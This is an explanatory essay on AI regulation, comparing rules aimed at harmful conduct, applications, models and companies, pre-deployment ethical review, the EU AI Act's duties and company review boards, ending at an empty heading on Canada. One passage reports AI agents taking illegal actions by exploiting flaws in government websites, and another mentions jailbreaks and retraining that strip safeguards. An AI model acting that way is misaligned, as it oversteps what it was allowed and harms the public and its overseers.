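# Reviewing AI applications before deployment, and whether to regulate uses or tools

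## Where rules on AI can be aimed, and when they can act

AI regulation consists of the laws, official guidance and review procedures that governments use to try to limit the harm AI does while people go on using it. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that more than 1,200 AI bills were introduced in US state legislatures in 2025, of which almost 150 became law. The press calls all of these "AI legislation", although some concern faked videos, some biased hiring software, and some the chance that a system escapes its developer's control. Anyone drafting such a law has to decide what it will apply to: something a person does with AI, a product built on AI, the program inside the product, or the company that makes the program.

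### From the model to the person affected

Suppose a company has built a language model, a program that has learned from a large body of text to produce text of its own, and four people use the same model for different purposes. A recruiter has it draft a job advert. Her colleague has it rank the applicants for another post. A patient describes chest pain and asks whether to see a doctor. A fraudster has it write an email that appears to come from a bank and asks for a password.

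That trained program on its own is the *model*, and the organisation that built it is the *developer*. An *application* is a model put to a particular purpose in a particular setting. Here, it is the ranking tool on the recruiter's screen, with its instructions, its access to the CVs and its list of the top five candidates. The employer who puts the tool to use is the *deployer*. The person affected by the output may never have used the software. This is true of the rejected applicant and the defrauded bank customer, but the patient is both user and affected person.

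Real chains are longer. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) list suppliers of data and computing power, hosting services, "adapters" who train an existing model further for a narrower job, and "integrators" who build it into other software.

The boundary between a model and an application can matter a good deal in a dispute. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface, according to a recital reproduced in *AI Act Documents*. The facial recognition company Clearview AI tried to draw a similar boundary. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), when regulators argued that its system violated privacy, the company replied that its recognition algorithm was a neutral component, separate from the database of faces. Clearview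 went on operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Differences in privacy law explain most of that outcome, so the case shows that the boundary can be disputed but gives little indication of where courts will draw it.

A business can also take on the legal obligations of a system's original provider if it gives a high-risk purpose to a general-purpose system that was not previously high-risk, according to the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). "Provider" is the Act's term for whoever develops a model or system and puts it on the market. An employer who turns an ordinary chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants could take on these obligations.

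### Four targets and two moments

A rule has a trigger, which determines when it applies, and a substance, which determines what people must then do. Here, a rule's "target" means its trigger.

Rules on *harmful conduct* apply to what one person does to another, with or without AI, so a fraudulent email is fraud whether a person or a model wrote it. Rules on the *application* apply to a model used for a given purpose, and they can take effect before it has affected anyone. Rules on the *model* apply to the trained program regardless of what a particular user does with it. Rules on the *company* apply to a firm because of its own features, such as its revenue or research spending, and can cover matters not tied to any single model, such as how well the firm guards its secrets. The last two categories can overlap. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025)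 describes possible laws that govern a company's activities as a whole but apply only because of a property of one of its models, such as the amount of computation used to train it.

A legislature can impose requirements before an AI system is used or respond after it causes harm. Curl and Rozenshtein class licensing and pre-deployment testing as preventive, and incident reporting and duties to take down content as responsive. Liability for damages serves both purposes, since it compensates victims afterwards and the prospect of paying gives companies a reason to take care beforehand. Prevention is more valuable where harm is hard to undo, but it requires lawmakers to predict that harm, which is difficult for a technology with so many uses. Responding later lets them learn from what went wrong, but only after people have been harmed.

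| Target | Before use | After harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conduct | (none) | The US TAKE IT DOWN Act: platforms must remove intimate images shared without consent once notified |
| Application | EU AI Act: requirements for systems that rank job applicants, from 2 December 2027 | Illinois's law against discriminatory AI in hiring |
| Model | EU AI Act: duties on providers of general-purpose models | US product liability for a defective component |
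| Company | New York's RAISE Act: developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks, from 1 January 2027 | California's SB 53: frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days |

One cell is empty because nobody can examine an act of fraud before someone commits it, though the threat of punishment may deter the fraudster.

The entry for rules aimed at the model after harm has occurred is the least settled. Under American product liability law, as Wang and colleagues explain, a component's supplier is liable for an injury if the component itself was defective, if integrating it into the larger product made it defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in the integration. This doctrine assumes that a court can tell the component from the product. A customer who trains a model further changes the component itself, so the court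 has to work out whose change caused the injury.

The details of the two company rules come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). An incident report follows something that has gone wrong, though not always an injury.

A single law can have several targets. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, describes the Act as regulating systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The duties on those models have applied since August 2025 and became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Rules on the same harm can also have different targets. The TAKE IT DOWN Act deals with fake intimate pictures once somebody has shared them, while the EU targets the applications that produce them. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview,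 lists these "nudification" apps among nine prohibited practices, and the ban on them took effect in December 2026.

Applied to the four uses of the language model, the EU's rules on applications give four different answers:

- **The job advert.** The European Commission would exempt a system that only writes up tasks and qualifications a human recruiter has already chosen. If the system itself works out which qualifications the job needs, the exemption goes, because that choice affects who has a chance of being hired.
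- **The ranking.** This is high-risk, one of the uses that the Act lists as needing extra safeguards. It stays high-risk even if a recruiter reviews the list and may overrule it.
- **The advice to the patient.** This may come under the high-risk rules by a separate route, for products such as medical devices that already need an outside safety assessment.
- **The fraudulent email.** This has no place in the scheme. Classification depends on the purpose the provider intends, and misuse is by definition outside that purpose. Fraud law has to deal with it.

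Under the Commission's draft, a system sold as suitable for almost anything counts as intended for high-risk uses too, unless the provider clearly and consistently excludes them. A provider therefore cannot avoid the high-risk category by leaving a system's purposes unstated. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes it.

The job advert also shows how much the reach of an application rule depends on its drafting. HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025, would have required an impact assessment for AI that makes decisions with a material effect on access to employment. An impact assessment is a written account of whom a system may harm and what will be done about it. The bill's definition of "decision" included the small choices leading up to a larger one. Ball and Ramakrishnan read this to mean that an employer who used a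 language model to help with a job description could conceivably have had to give the state an assessment. Both texts regulate uses, but on this reading they treat the same job advert differently.

### Two proposals behind "regulate uses, not tools"

People who say that the law should regulate uses and not tools may mean that it should punish misuse, or that somebody should review sensitive applications before they go live. Under the first approach, anyone can build and deploy what they like, but those who defraud, defame or discriminate are punished. Under the second, the reviewer can change an application, attach conditions to it or stop it. Neither approach regulates the model itself. If the law only punishes misuse, the recruiter's colleague can switch on the ranking tool this afternoon, and he faces legal consequences only after a rejected applicant shows that it discriminated against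 her. If a review is required, he has to wait for the reviewer's decision before using the tool.

Wang and colleagues recommend that regulation follow "use cases and impact", a phrase that could cover both reviewing uses before deployment and penalizing harm afterward. But a person can support one and reject the other. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that identity fraud and the distribution of child sexual abuse material are already illegal, and they don't object to that. They object to use-based laws like HB 1709, which would have required businesses to file plans and assessments for a very wide range of harmless uses, though they allow that some rules on particular uses may be warranted. Someone else might want every hiring tool reviewed but think it unfair to make a company pay damages for harm that nobody had foreseen if it had completed the review honestly.

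The fraudster shows from another side why the two come apart. He will not be submitting his email for review.

### What an ethical review asks

The proposal examined here is for an *ethical* review, rather than a purely technical one or a legal checklist. The difference is easiest to see in the ranking tool.

A technical test measures how well the tool does its job. Wang and colleagues describe the usual method, which is to hold back some records whose outcomes are known, run the system on them and compare its results with those outcomes. Imagine 1,000 past applicants, of whom 100 have a long gap in their work history, and two tools that each misjudge 100 people, making both 90 per cent accurate. Tool A misjudges 10 of the applicants with a gap and 90 of the other 900, so everyone has a 10 per cent chance of being misjudged. Tool B misjudges 60 of the applicants with a gap and 40 of the rest.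 Under Tool B, an applicant who took years off to look after a parent has a 60 per cent chance of being misjudged, compared with under 5 per cent for applicants without a gap.

Better testing would reveal this, and evaluators commonly check whether a system burdens some groups more than others. But testing can't settle which pattern of error is acceptable. Somebody has to make that choice, and it isn't a technical one. Curl and Rozenshtein note that researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of which exclude one another, so a developer who satisfies one may be unable to satisfy another.

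A legal review instead considers whether a rule forbids the tool or attaches conditions to it. Unlike sex or race, a gap in a CV is not usually a protected characteristic, so Tool B might pass, although a claim could follow if most of the people with gaps turned out to be women. A tool that complies with one statute may also break another. The Commission warns in its draft guidelines that a system's appearance among the examples does not make its use lawful.

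Ethical reviewers use the results of both exercises but also ask questions that neither covers. They ask whether the task should be automated at all, even if the tool is accurate and legal. They ask who is harmed by the errors and how well those people can cope with them. A good candidate who is wrongly rejected may have been looking for work for a year, while the employer has others to choose from. Reviewers also ask whether the people affected can object, which requires that they know a machine ranked them, that they can find out why, and that someone with the power to change the result will listen. In the patient's case, they ask whether someone falsely reassured about chest pain can still easily reach a doctor.

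The three kinds of scrutiny overlap in practice. When a legislature makes impact assessments compulsory, as Colorado's did for high-risk systems in its 2024 AI Act, part of the ethical inquiry becomes a legal duty. An organization can still complete an assessment without asking whether the tool should exist.

### Why general-purpose models sharpened the question

For most of the past decade it mattered less whether a rule was aimed at the tool or at the use, because each tool was built for a particular use. The developer of a credit-scoring system, often working with the lender, trained it on loan records to predict repayment, and everyone involved knew what it was for. A rule about the system was in effect a rule about lending. Wang and colleagues observe that these *task-specific* systems, whether they scored borrowers, tenants or job applicants, all aided decision-making and raised the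 same concerns about fairness, transparency and accountability. One set of safeguards could plausibly serve for all of them.

Developers build a *general-purpose model* differently, by training it to predict missing pieces of text. Through this training, it learns to do many things nobody specifically prepared it for. The same model can screen tenants, write children's stories, draft contracts and produce computer code. A children's story raises questions of suitability and authorship, a contract raises questions of confidentiality and invented facts, and code may contain security holes. The developer often cannot know which use a customer has in mind, and the customer may know very little about how the model was built.

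For the same reason, general-purpose models are harder to test. Someone evaluating a credit-scoring system knows the task and what kinds of input to expect, and a colleague can repeat the test. A general-purpose model has no single task, so evaluators measure broad abilities such as reasoning, and those scores often only weakly predict how the model will perform in a particular clinic or personnel office. Instructions and further training added downstream can also change the model's behaviour after testing.

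Legislation has reflected the change unevenly. The European Commission's original proposal of 2021 sorted AI by level of risk, and the Council and the Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models before the Act became law in 2024. In the United States, Wang and colleagues found bills that mix the two kinds of system. A New Mexico bill would have required disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an output, which makes sense for a credit score but little sense for a chatbot. A New York bill defined AI in terms of predictions and decisions, but its provisions on the theft of model parameters were plainly aimed at generative systems.

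Wang and colleagues conclude that a model with so many uses is a poor target for regulation, and that rules should generally apply to applications and their consequences. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who are concerned with the most powerful systems, draw a different conclusion from the same facts. They think legislators cannot foresee all those uses, and would apply the rules to the companies instead.

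## The view that law should punish harmful conduct and leave the technology alone

Matt Perault, Andrew Ng and Jeremy Howard have each compared AI with something familiar to argue that the law should punish people who misuse it and put no special duties on its makers.

Perault works on policy at the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) writes that if someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker, and lawmakers see no need for a separate code on how to make hammers. He finds the same pattern in the history of the internet. Congress encouraged its growth in the 1990s without burdening TCP/IP, the protocol that lets computers on different networks exchange data, or the protocols behind websites and email. Anyone could build on these protocols, and anyone who used them to break the law was liable.

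In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2024) gives the example of the electric motor, which can drive a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If motor manufacturers were liable for every harmful use, he argues, they would close down or sell motors too weak to be very useful. That might prevent some bombs, but people would also lose their blenders and dialysis machines. Regulators who look at the finished product can require blenders to be safe and ban certain munitions.

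In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023), who runs the AI research lab Answer.AI, compares models to computers, pens and paper. He points out that anyone may build a computer or make paper without having to ensure that buyers use it only for good.

All three have a commercial interest in light regulation of models. Perault's employer invests in start-ups, and he argues openly on behalf of "Little Tech". Ng's venture firm, AI Fund, has published a version of the motor argument on its website. Howard does not sell the underlying technology either, and he has described some of his submissions as personal. The other side has commercial interests too. Howard notes that many of the people who wrote a 2023 white paper on regulating the most advanced models had connections to OpenAI and Google, which licensing could protect from competitors. Nor is the preference for regulating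 uses limited to people with a stake. The newsletter essay *How should AI be regulated?* describes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan as a cautious sceptic about AI, and he also prefers rules on applications.

Put together, their argument runs as follows:

1. A model harms nobody until someone uses it.
2. The law already forbids fraud, discrimination and assault, whatever the means.
3. The maker of a general tool cannot foresee or control what others do with it.
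4. Duties on makers therefore burden honest developers without deterring offenders.

### Does harm depend on use?

Howard defends the strictest form of the first claim. A model is a mathematical function that turns one set of numbers into another, and it has no effect on the world until somebody connects it to something. He concludes that developing a model cannot in itself be harmful. Connecting one to a hospital or a chemical laboratory can be harmful, and for such uses he accepts disclosure duties and, in some cases, advance safety checks. He is therefore less opposed to early intervention than the comparison with pen and paper suggests.

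This view runs into difficulty when a harmful use has no guilty user. Someone who swings a hammer at another person has chosen to do it. *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails* (Dhar and Sedoc, 2026) describes an October 2026 report by Anthropic that some of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, had taken illegal actions by exploiting flaws in government websites. The agents were in use, so Howard's claim still holds, but if nobody intended the illegal actions, there may be no one to convict of a crime that requires intent.

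Civil law can fill some of this gap by making someone pay damages without proof of intent. An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes a bill under which defendants could not escape liability by arguing that the AI had caused the harm autonomously. The bill applies to those who developed or modified the AI as well as those who used it, so filling the gap this way can make developers liable too.

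### Does existing law cover the harm?

John Chisholm writes in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have* (October 2026) that "there is no AI exemption." Civil-rights law governs hiring by algorithm, and antitrust law forbids price-fixing by software as well as by people. His best example is a Canadian case in which a chatbot on Air Canada's website invented a refund policy, and the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and held the airline negligent.

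Chisholm also thinks courts learn better than legislatures, because judges adjust the law as disputes reach them, while a statute drafted in alarm may lock in mistaken guesses. He would still accept a rule made before anyone is hurt if lawmakers could identify the danger, show why current law falls short, and tailor the rule to that danger.

Opponents generally accept that existing law applies but question whether it is good enough. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote in November that the most advanced models "are not exempt from the laws already on the books", and in the next sentence asked Congress for more. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, argue that governments create later problems when they stretch laws written for other industries and purposes. In June 2026, for instance, the US Commerce Department used export controls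 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. The department was able to apply an old law to a new problem, but the public had few ways to follow or contest the decision.

They also read the history of the internet differently from Perault. They write that Congress never dealt with the problems created by search engines, app stores and data brokers, and that this led to concentrated markets and widespread corporate surveillance. The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because the complaint is about businesses built on top of the protocols, which is where Perault says regulation belongs. The internet is a good precedent for leaving the underlying technology alone only if lawmakers then regulate what people build with it.

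The claim that existing law suffices is also hard to combine with the claim that makers should be left alone, because existing law sometimes applies to makers. Chisholm himself says that negligence law applies to developers and that courts are weighing defective design claims against them. Howard, by contrast, says that when someone misuses a general-purpose tool, the toolmaker does not get into trouble.

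The policy framework that the White House published in March 2026 would let states keep enforcing general laws against AI developers but bar them from penalizing a developer for a third party's unlawful conduct involving its model, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *The White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These provisions could conflict if a state's ordinary negligence law held a developer partly responsible for a misuse it should have foreseen. Blocking that claim would give AI developers the exemption that Chisholm says they do not have. The framework is not binding, as WilmerHale's *White House Releases National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains, so Congress would have to settle the conflict.

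### What can a maker foresee or control?

Ng gives an example of what a developer cannot know. A customer who liked a kettle and a spammer who has never seen it may both ask a model to help write a favourable review. Their requests can look the same, and Ng does not know how anyone could train a model to tell them apart.

Control is even weaker once a developer publishes a model's trained parameters. Anyone can then copy and alter this *open-weight* model, and further training can remove its safeguards. Even when a model stays on the developer's servers, users can find "jailbreaks", requests worded to get around its refusals. Howard (2024), in *Politicians can't change math*, concludes that no one can guarantee that a released model will never cause harm, because other people can change it.

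Ng and Howard were attacking SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill was much narrower than a law against harmful motors, and a motor law with similar limits would not affect makers of blender motors. According to *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a summary by the bill's supporters, it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ calculations in training. It addressed extreme harms, such as a cyberattack causing over $500 million in damage or the creation of a biological weapon.

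The two sides also described the duty differently. According to Howard, developers had to give an assurance, under penalty of perjury, that a model had no hazardous capability even if someone altered up to a quarter of its parameters. The supporters wrote of "reasonable safeguards". Howard has a strong objection to requiring a guarantee, but it applies only weakly to a duty of care, because a developer who cannot rule out every misuse can still test for a known danger and take precautions. Negligence law expects roughly the same of people in other trades.

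Dhar and Sedoc, of New York University, give a newer argument that guarantees are unattainable. They built DBOT, a system of AI agents that imitates the stock valuations of their colleague Aswath Damodaran. DBOT may value the same company differently twice in a day even if nothing has changed, whereas Damodaran would give the same answer. About two-thirds of its valuations fall within 7 per cent of their average, so if the average for a share is $100, roughly one run in three gives a price below $93 or above $107. The researchers have reduced this variation but cannot eliminate it.

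Dhar and Sedoc conclude that rules should apply to how AI is used. A financial application might have to disclose how much its answers vary, which would matter less for software that helps design a house. A companion chatbot might have to check users' ages and detect signs that someone is at risk. These requirements would apply before anything had gone wrong, so Dhar and Sedoc do not support relying on punishment alone.

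Their evidence also makes it harder to put all the blame on the user. The person holding a hammer controls the blow and its maker does not, but neither the developer nor the user of DBOT can predict exactly what it will produce. If unpredictability excuses one of them, it partly excuses the other.

Other writers took milder positions that autumn. Ben Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, starts from existing laws applied industry by industry, but says he tried to approach proposals for rules on AI labs with an open mind. Bronwyn Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, considers the risks in industries that use AI as important as those of the most advanced models, a view compatible with regulating both the industries and the models.

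### Do duties on makers deter offenders?

Perault argues that rules based on the mathematics of a model make it harder for small companies to build one, but leave a criminal who uses AI for fraud just as liable as before. The point about liability is correct, but a safeguard that works makes the crime harder to commit, which can help potential victims even when the penalty stays the same.

Howard doubts that restrictions would stop determined people. Those shut out of the best models could steal one or, at 2023 prices, train their own for about $100 million. A government or a large company could do this, but a scammer writing fake bank emails doesn't have that kind of money, and may give up after a few refusals or look for an open-weight model. A duty on makers could therefore have some effect on scammers even if it failed completely against governments and large companies.

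### Two laws that punish the use

In *Regulate AI Applications, Not Technology* (2024), Ng presented two measures as models for other lawmakers: a federal ban on fake product reviews and the DEFIANCE Act, a bill on sexual deepfakes (realistic fabricated images of real people).

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, announced the ban in August 2024, and it took effect that October. It covers writing, buying or selling fake reviews, including AI-generated ones, with penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026). The first public enforcement came on 22 December 2025, when the agency sent warning letters to ten companies, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*. A settlement with a maker of height supplements followed, then a lawsuit in May 2026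 against Premium Home Service, a supposed home-repair business that allegedly employed no technicians. The fake reviews in that case allegedly came from employees, relatives and paid suppliers, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*. The case therefore provides little evidence of how well the ban works against text that a model can reword endlessly, which was Ng's worry.

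Ng praised the FTC for not pursuing the makers of general-purpose models over fake reviews. But a few weeks later the agency pursued Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant with a feature for generating reviews. Some subscribers had allegedly produced tens of thousands of them. The FTC, then under Lina Khan, thought that fake reviews were the feature's "likely only use", according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025). In a settlement, Rytr agreed to stop selling any service for generating reviews.

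Under new leadership, the FTC cancelled that settlement on the same day it sent the ten warning letters. Its head of consumer protection objected to condemning a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner". The law firm Fox Rothschild saw a shift in enforcement from platforms that can produce fakes to the people who publish them (*FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus*, 2026).

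Ng defines an application as a technology used to meet a particular need, and a review generator fits that definition. Someone who wants to regulate applications could therefore have supported the original order, so Ng's distinction does not settle which decision was right. Only someone who thinks the law should punish just the harmful act has a clear reason to oppose the order.

The DEFIANCE Act is still not law. The Senate had passed it when Ng wrote in 2024, but the House did not. The Senate passed a new version on 13 January 2026, but the House had not voted on it by 17 November, when CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* reported on the campaign for it. If the House does not pass it before this Congress ends, supporters will have to start again.

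The bill would let people shown in sexual deepfakes sue anyone who knowingly made or shared the images without their consent. It would extend a right that Congress created in 2022 for real intimate images. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* puts the damages at $150,000, or $250,000 if there is a link to assault, stalking or harassment. Ng's example thus shows that existing law does not always cover a harm "by any means", although he favours another law about conduct as the remedy.

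### What punishment needs in order to work

A penalty can deter people even when they rarely face it. Suppose a fake review earns a business $50. The maximum fine is about a thousand times larger, so faking reviews becomes unprofitable once regulators catch and fully fine more than about one in a thousand fake reviews. But raising a fine beyond what the offender can pay adds no deterrence. Premium Home Service allegedly created more than 15,000 fictitious business profiles, according to Olshan's *DOJ and Illinois AG Target Alleged “Fake Local” Lead Generation Scheme*. If each profile had one fake review, the maximum fine would total almost $800 million, and a business with no technicians is unlikely to have that much.

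Punishing harmful conduct also requires finding the offender. Fake reviews are a fairly easy case because they promote a business, which gives investigators somewhere to start. Even so, Illinois's attorney general said in the Justice Department's *Department of Justice Files Complaint Against Best GDR LLC* that Premium Home Service had "spent years" on the scheme. A deepfake often identifies nobody but its victim. Paris Hilton says that more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online. A right to sue each person responsible is much less useful to her when she would first have to identify them all.

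Victims must know that they have been harmed. If a ranking tool marks a job applicant down for a gap in her CV, she sees only the rejection. The evidence that the tool treats people like her worse is in the results for hundreds of other applicants, which she cannot see. The DEFIANCE Act gives victims ten years to sue from the day they find the image, but that helps only those who find it.

Last, compensation has to be able to repair the damage. A refund does that for a customer cheated over a boiler repair. A court can order a defendant to delete a deepfake, but other people may have copies. If a chatbot wrongly reassures a patient with chest pain and the patient dies, paying the family can't undo the death.

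To strengthen weak enforcement, Perault would train prosecutors to build cases involving AI and help agencies share what they know. This would answer much of the objection. Investigators with enough staff and legal powers could test a hiring tool on many applicants without waiting for a complaint, and could trace some of the people who hide behind false names.

So far, the added funding has not come. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) described the FTC as enforcing the review ban with "limited resources". The White House framework follows Perault's approach closely in other respects, but DHInsights reports that it would give existing agencies more AI oversight work without dedicated funding. Better funding would also help most with harms where there is evidence and a defendant who can pay. It would help the patient only if the prospect of a lawsuit had already made the company more careful.

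## The view that sensitive applications should be reviewed before they are used

People who want review before deployment mostly agree that the law should punish fraud and discrimination. But a penalty works only if a victim has noticed the harm, thinks it worth pursuing and can still get something useful from a court. When AI makes decisions about large numbers of people, there is often no victim who meets all three conditions.

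### Harms that a lawsuit reaches late or not at all

Some harms are hidden from the people who suffer them. The applicant marked down for a gap in her CV was one example. O'Keefe (2026) gives a more alarming one in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, an essay published in May by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). He imagines a system that merges information the US government has lawfully collected, from security cameras to mortgage applications, and uses it to identify possible crimes, obtain warrants and recommend whom to prosecute. A malicious government could use the system against opponents and spare allies. Every defendant might be guilty, so the abuse would lie in whom the government chose not to charge. Defendants cannot see who was spared, and selective prosecution is a hard defence to win.

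Reviewing an application before launch can reveal patterns of harm that no single victim could see. A reviewer can ask for the error rates by group of a tool that ranks applicants, while an applicant it rejects has only her own rejection letter.

Other harms are spread across so many people that no one person has enough at stake to sue. Suppose a fault in benefits software underpays 50,000 people by $4 a month. The government keeps $2.4 million a year that it owes, but each claimant loses only $48, which is too little to justify hiring a lawyer and perhaps too little to notice. A class action could pool the claims, but only after someone had spotted the fault.

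Some harms can't be undone. A department can pay a late benefit with interest, but it can't give back the flat the claimant lost while waiting.

The last argument for early review is that problems are easier and cheaper to fix before launch. A team that finds a misleading data field before launch removes it and reruns the tests. If the team finds it six months after launch, and the system handles 2,000 claims a week, it also has to check about 52,000 past decisions. Some of those claimants will have moved, given up or died. Staff will also have built their routines around the system, and a supplier may charge for changes it would have included in the original job.

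A system costs least to change early on, when people know least about it. Canada's federal government deals with this by making departments complete the same assessment twice, at the start of the design phase and again just before launch. Even then, some faults will appear only in use. Review beforehand can therefore catch only some harms early, and its more careful supporters also want monitoring afterwards.

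### Borrowing from the review of medical research

A scientist at an American university must usually get approval from an institutional review board, a committee that examines research on human subjects, before testing a drug on people. Congress began generally requiring these boards in 1974, after the exposure of the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men's syphilis untreated for decades without telling them what they had. The men could not complain about a harm they did not know of, and no court could restore their health once they learned of it.

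Supporters of AI review borrow several features of this system. A committee of people from outside the project examines a plan before it exposes anyone to risk. The committee weighs the risks to the subjects against the expected benefit, and it can ask for changes or reject the plan.

Medicine's consent requirement is harder to apply to AI applications. A patient can refuse to join a drug trial, but a person who claims a benefit or applies for a job generally has to accept whatever system the office uses. The reviewer's judgement must partly replace the decision a patient would make, so it matters more who the reviewer is.

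Existing review boards often decline AI projects because the federal rules they apply, known as the Common Rule, protect human subjects. A human subject is a living person whom the researcher deals with directly, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. Suppose a university team trains a ranking tool on 10,000 old CVs after removing everything that could identify their owners. The team has met no one and holds no identifiable information, so the board will normally conclude that it has nothing to review. The applicants whom the finished tool rejects two years later were never part of the research. Under the Common Rule, even a board with jurisdiction should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, and those effects are most of what matters with a ranking tool.

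Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science in companies, government, universities and nonprofits for *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*. Six of them described shortcomings of institutional review boards: they are little known in industry, data projects are often exempt from their review, and they were not designed to monitor a product over years of use. None of the 17 thought such a board was sufficient for AI. Stanford University has set up a separate board to review the wider social risks of research, and some companies and public bodies now have their own review boards.

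### Company review boards

Eight of the 17 interviewees worked somewhere with a board or committee that reviewed algorithms. Four were in health care, two in finance, one in technology and one in government. Hadley and colleagues chose people likely to take part in such work, so the proportion is weak evidence about companies in general, but the interviews provide a rare description of what these boards do.

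Board membership varied by sector. The finance boards consisted of risk officers who consulted data scientists when needed. One health board had to include a regulatory expert, a biostatistician and an operational manager, and could call in a specialist in health equity. The government board included researchers, privacy officers, and members from industry and nonprofits.

What triggered a review varied even more. The two finance boards and two of the health boards looked at every algorithm, and the finance boards examined the riskier ones more closely. Two boards read only the documentation. One health board reviewed a project when its developers asked, which left the decision to the people with the most reason to avoid a review.

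Five of the eight boards could stop a project, three in health care and the two in finance. Of these health care boards, one decided by majority vote, one by unanimous vote, and one left the decision to its co-chairs. The finance boards decided by consensus. The remaining three boards, including the only one at a technology company, could only advise.

Review times varied widely. A low-risk financial model might be approved almost instantly, while a complicated one took between two weeks and a month. In one health organisation, reviewing a tool meant to work with electronic health records could take more than a year, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks each.

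Hardly anyone could say whether their board was succeeding. Some counted reviews or overdue findings. One finance board measured success by the absence of public failures, which is a poor test of a process meant to catch harms the public does not see. Others wanted to count the mistakes reviewers caught before launch, which is a better measure, although a low count could mean either that developers made few mistakes or that reviewers missed them.

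The boards also cost money and slow things down. Sirpa Rautio, director of the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), has called assessing rights risks "good practice and good for business" because it builds trust and gives companies legal certainty. But of the 17 people Hadley and colleagues interviewed, 13 named a tension between responsible AI and profit. One interviewee said that staff who did this work were often among the first to be fired because their successes were invisible. Both accounts could be true, since a review may benefit a company in the long run even if it looks like an unproductive delay in this quarter's budget.

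### The EU's two sets of duties

A company can abolish a board that it set up voluntarily. In the European Union, the AI Act will legally require checks on high-risk applications from 2 December 2027, after a delay, and divides them between the provider and some deployers.

Before selling a hiring tool, the provider must have a process for managing the tool's risks, check the data used to develop it, document how it works and design it so that a person can oversee it. For hiring and most of the other listed uses, the provider then certifies its own compliance without needing approval from an outside body, though national authorities can later investigate the tool and order it off the market.

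Certain deployers must then carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment before they first use the system. According to the European Commission's online text of *Article 27*, public bodies and private organisations that provide public services must do this for nearly all the high-risk uses on the Act's list. So must any business that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A city council that used AI to rank job applicants would therefore have to do an assessment. The private employer in the running example would not, although its tool is just as high-risk and its rejected applicants are no better placed to complain. A clinic would also be exempt if its chatbot counted as high-risk only because it was a medical device.

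The deployer must describe the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will do so, and which groups of people the system is likely to affect. It must also set out the specific risks to those people, the arrangements for human oversight, and what it will do if the risks come about, including how people can complain. These requirements are sensible, but they don't include considering whether a machine should do the task at all, which is where an ethical reviewer would begin.

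A deployer may reuse an earlier assessment of a similar case or rely on one the provider has already made. This spares a small council from repeating work it is badly equipped to do. But the Act requires the assessment to cover the people affected "in the specific context", and a provider in another country may not know, for example, that half the claimants in a district don't speak the language of the form.

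When the deployer has finished its own review, it sends the result to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices products under the Act. Under Article 27, the deployer doesn't have to wait for a reply and the authority doesn't approve or reject the use, so only the deployer can decide against it at that stage.

With so little outside control, a lot depends on the questionnaire that deployers fill in. The EU's AI Office has drafted one that follows the structure of Article 27, and deployers will have to use it once it is final. The European Commission published *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* on 16 November 2026, inviting comments until 15 January 2027 and asking for deployers willing to try the draft on one of their own systems. ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions,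 had called for meaningful public consultation on the questionnaire.

It is less certain that the people affected will have a say in each assessment. *Proposing PaFRIA*, a preprint, notes that one of the Act's recitals suggests involving them, and designs a participatory version of the process to try to fill in what the recital leaves open. But a recital only helps to interpret a law, and Article 27 itself contains no such duty. FRA was more concerned with the authorities that receive the assessments, and asked governments to give them enough money, staff and technical support. Without these, an authority could end up reading very few of the assessments it receives.

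### Canada's points system

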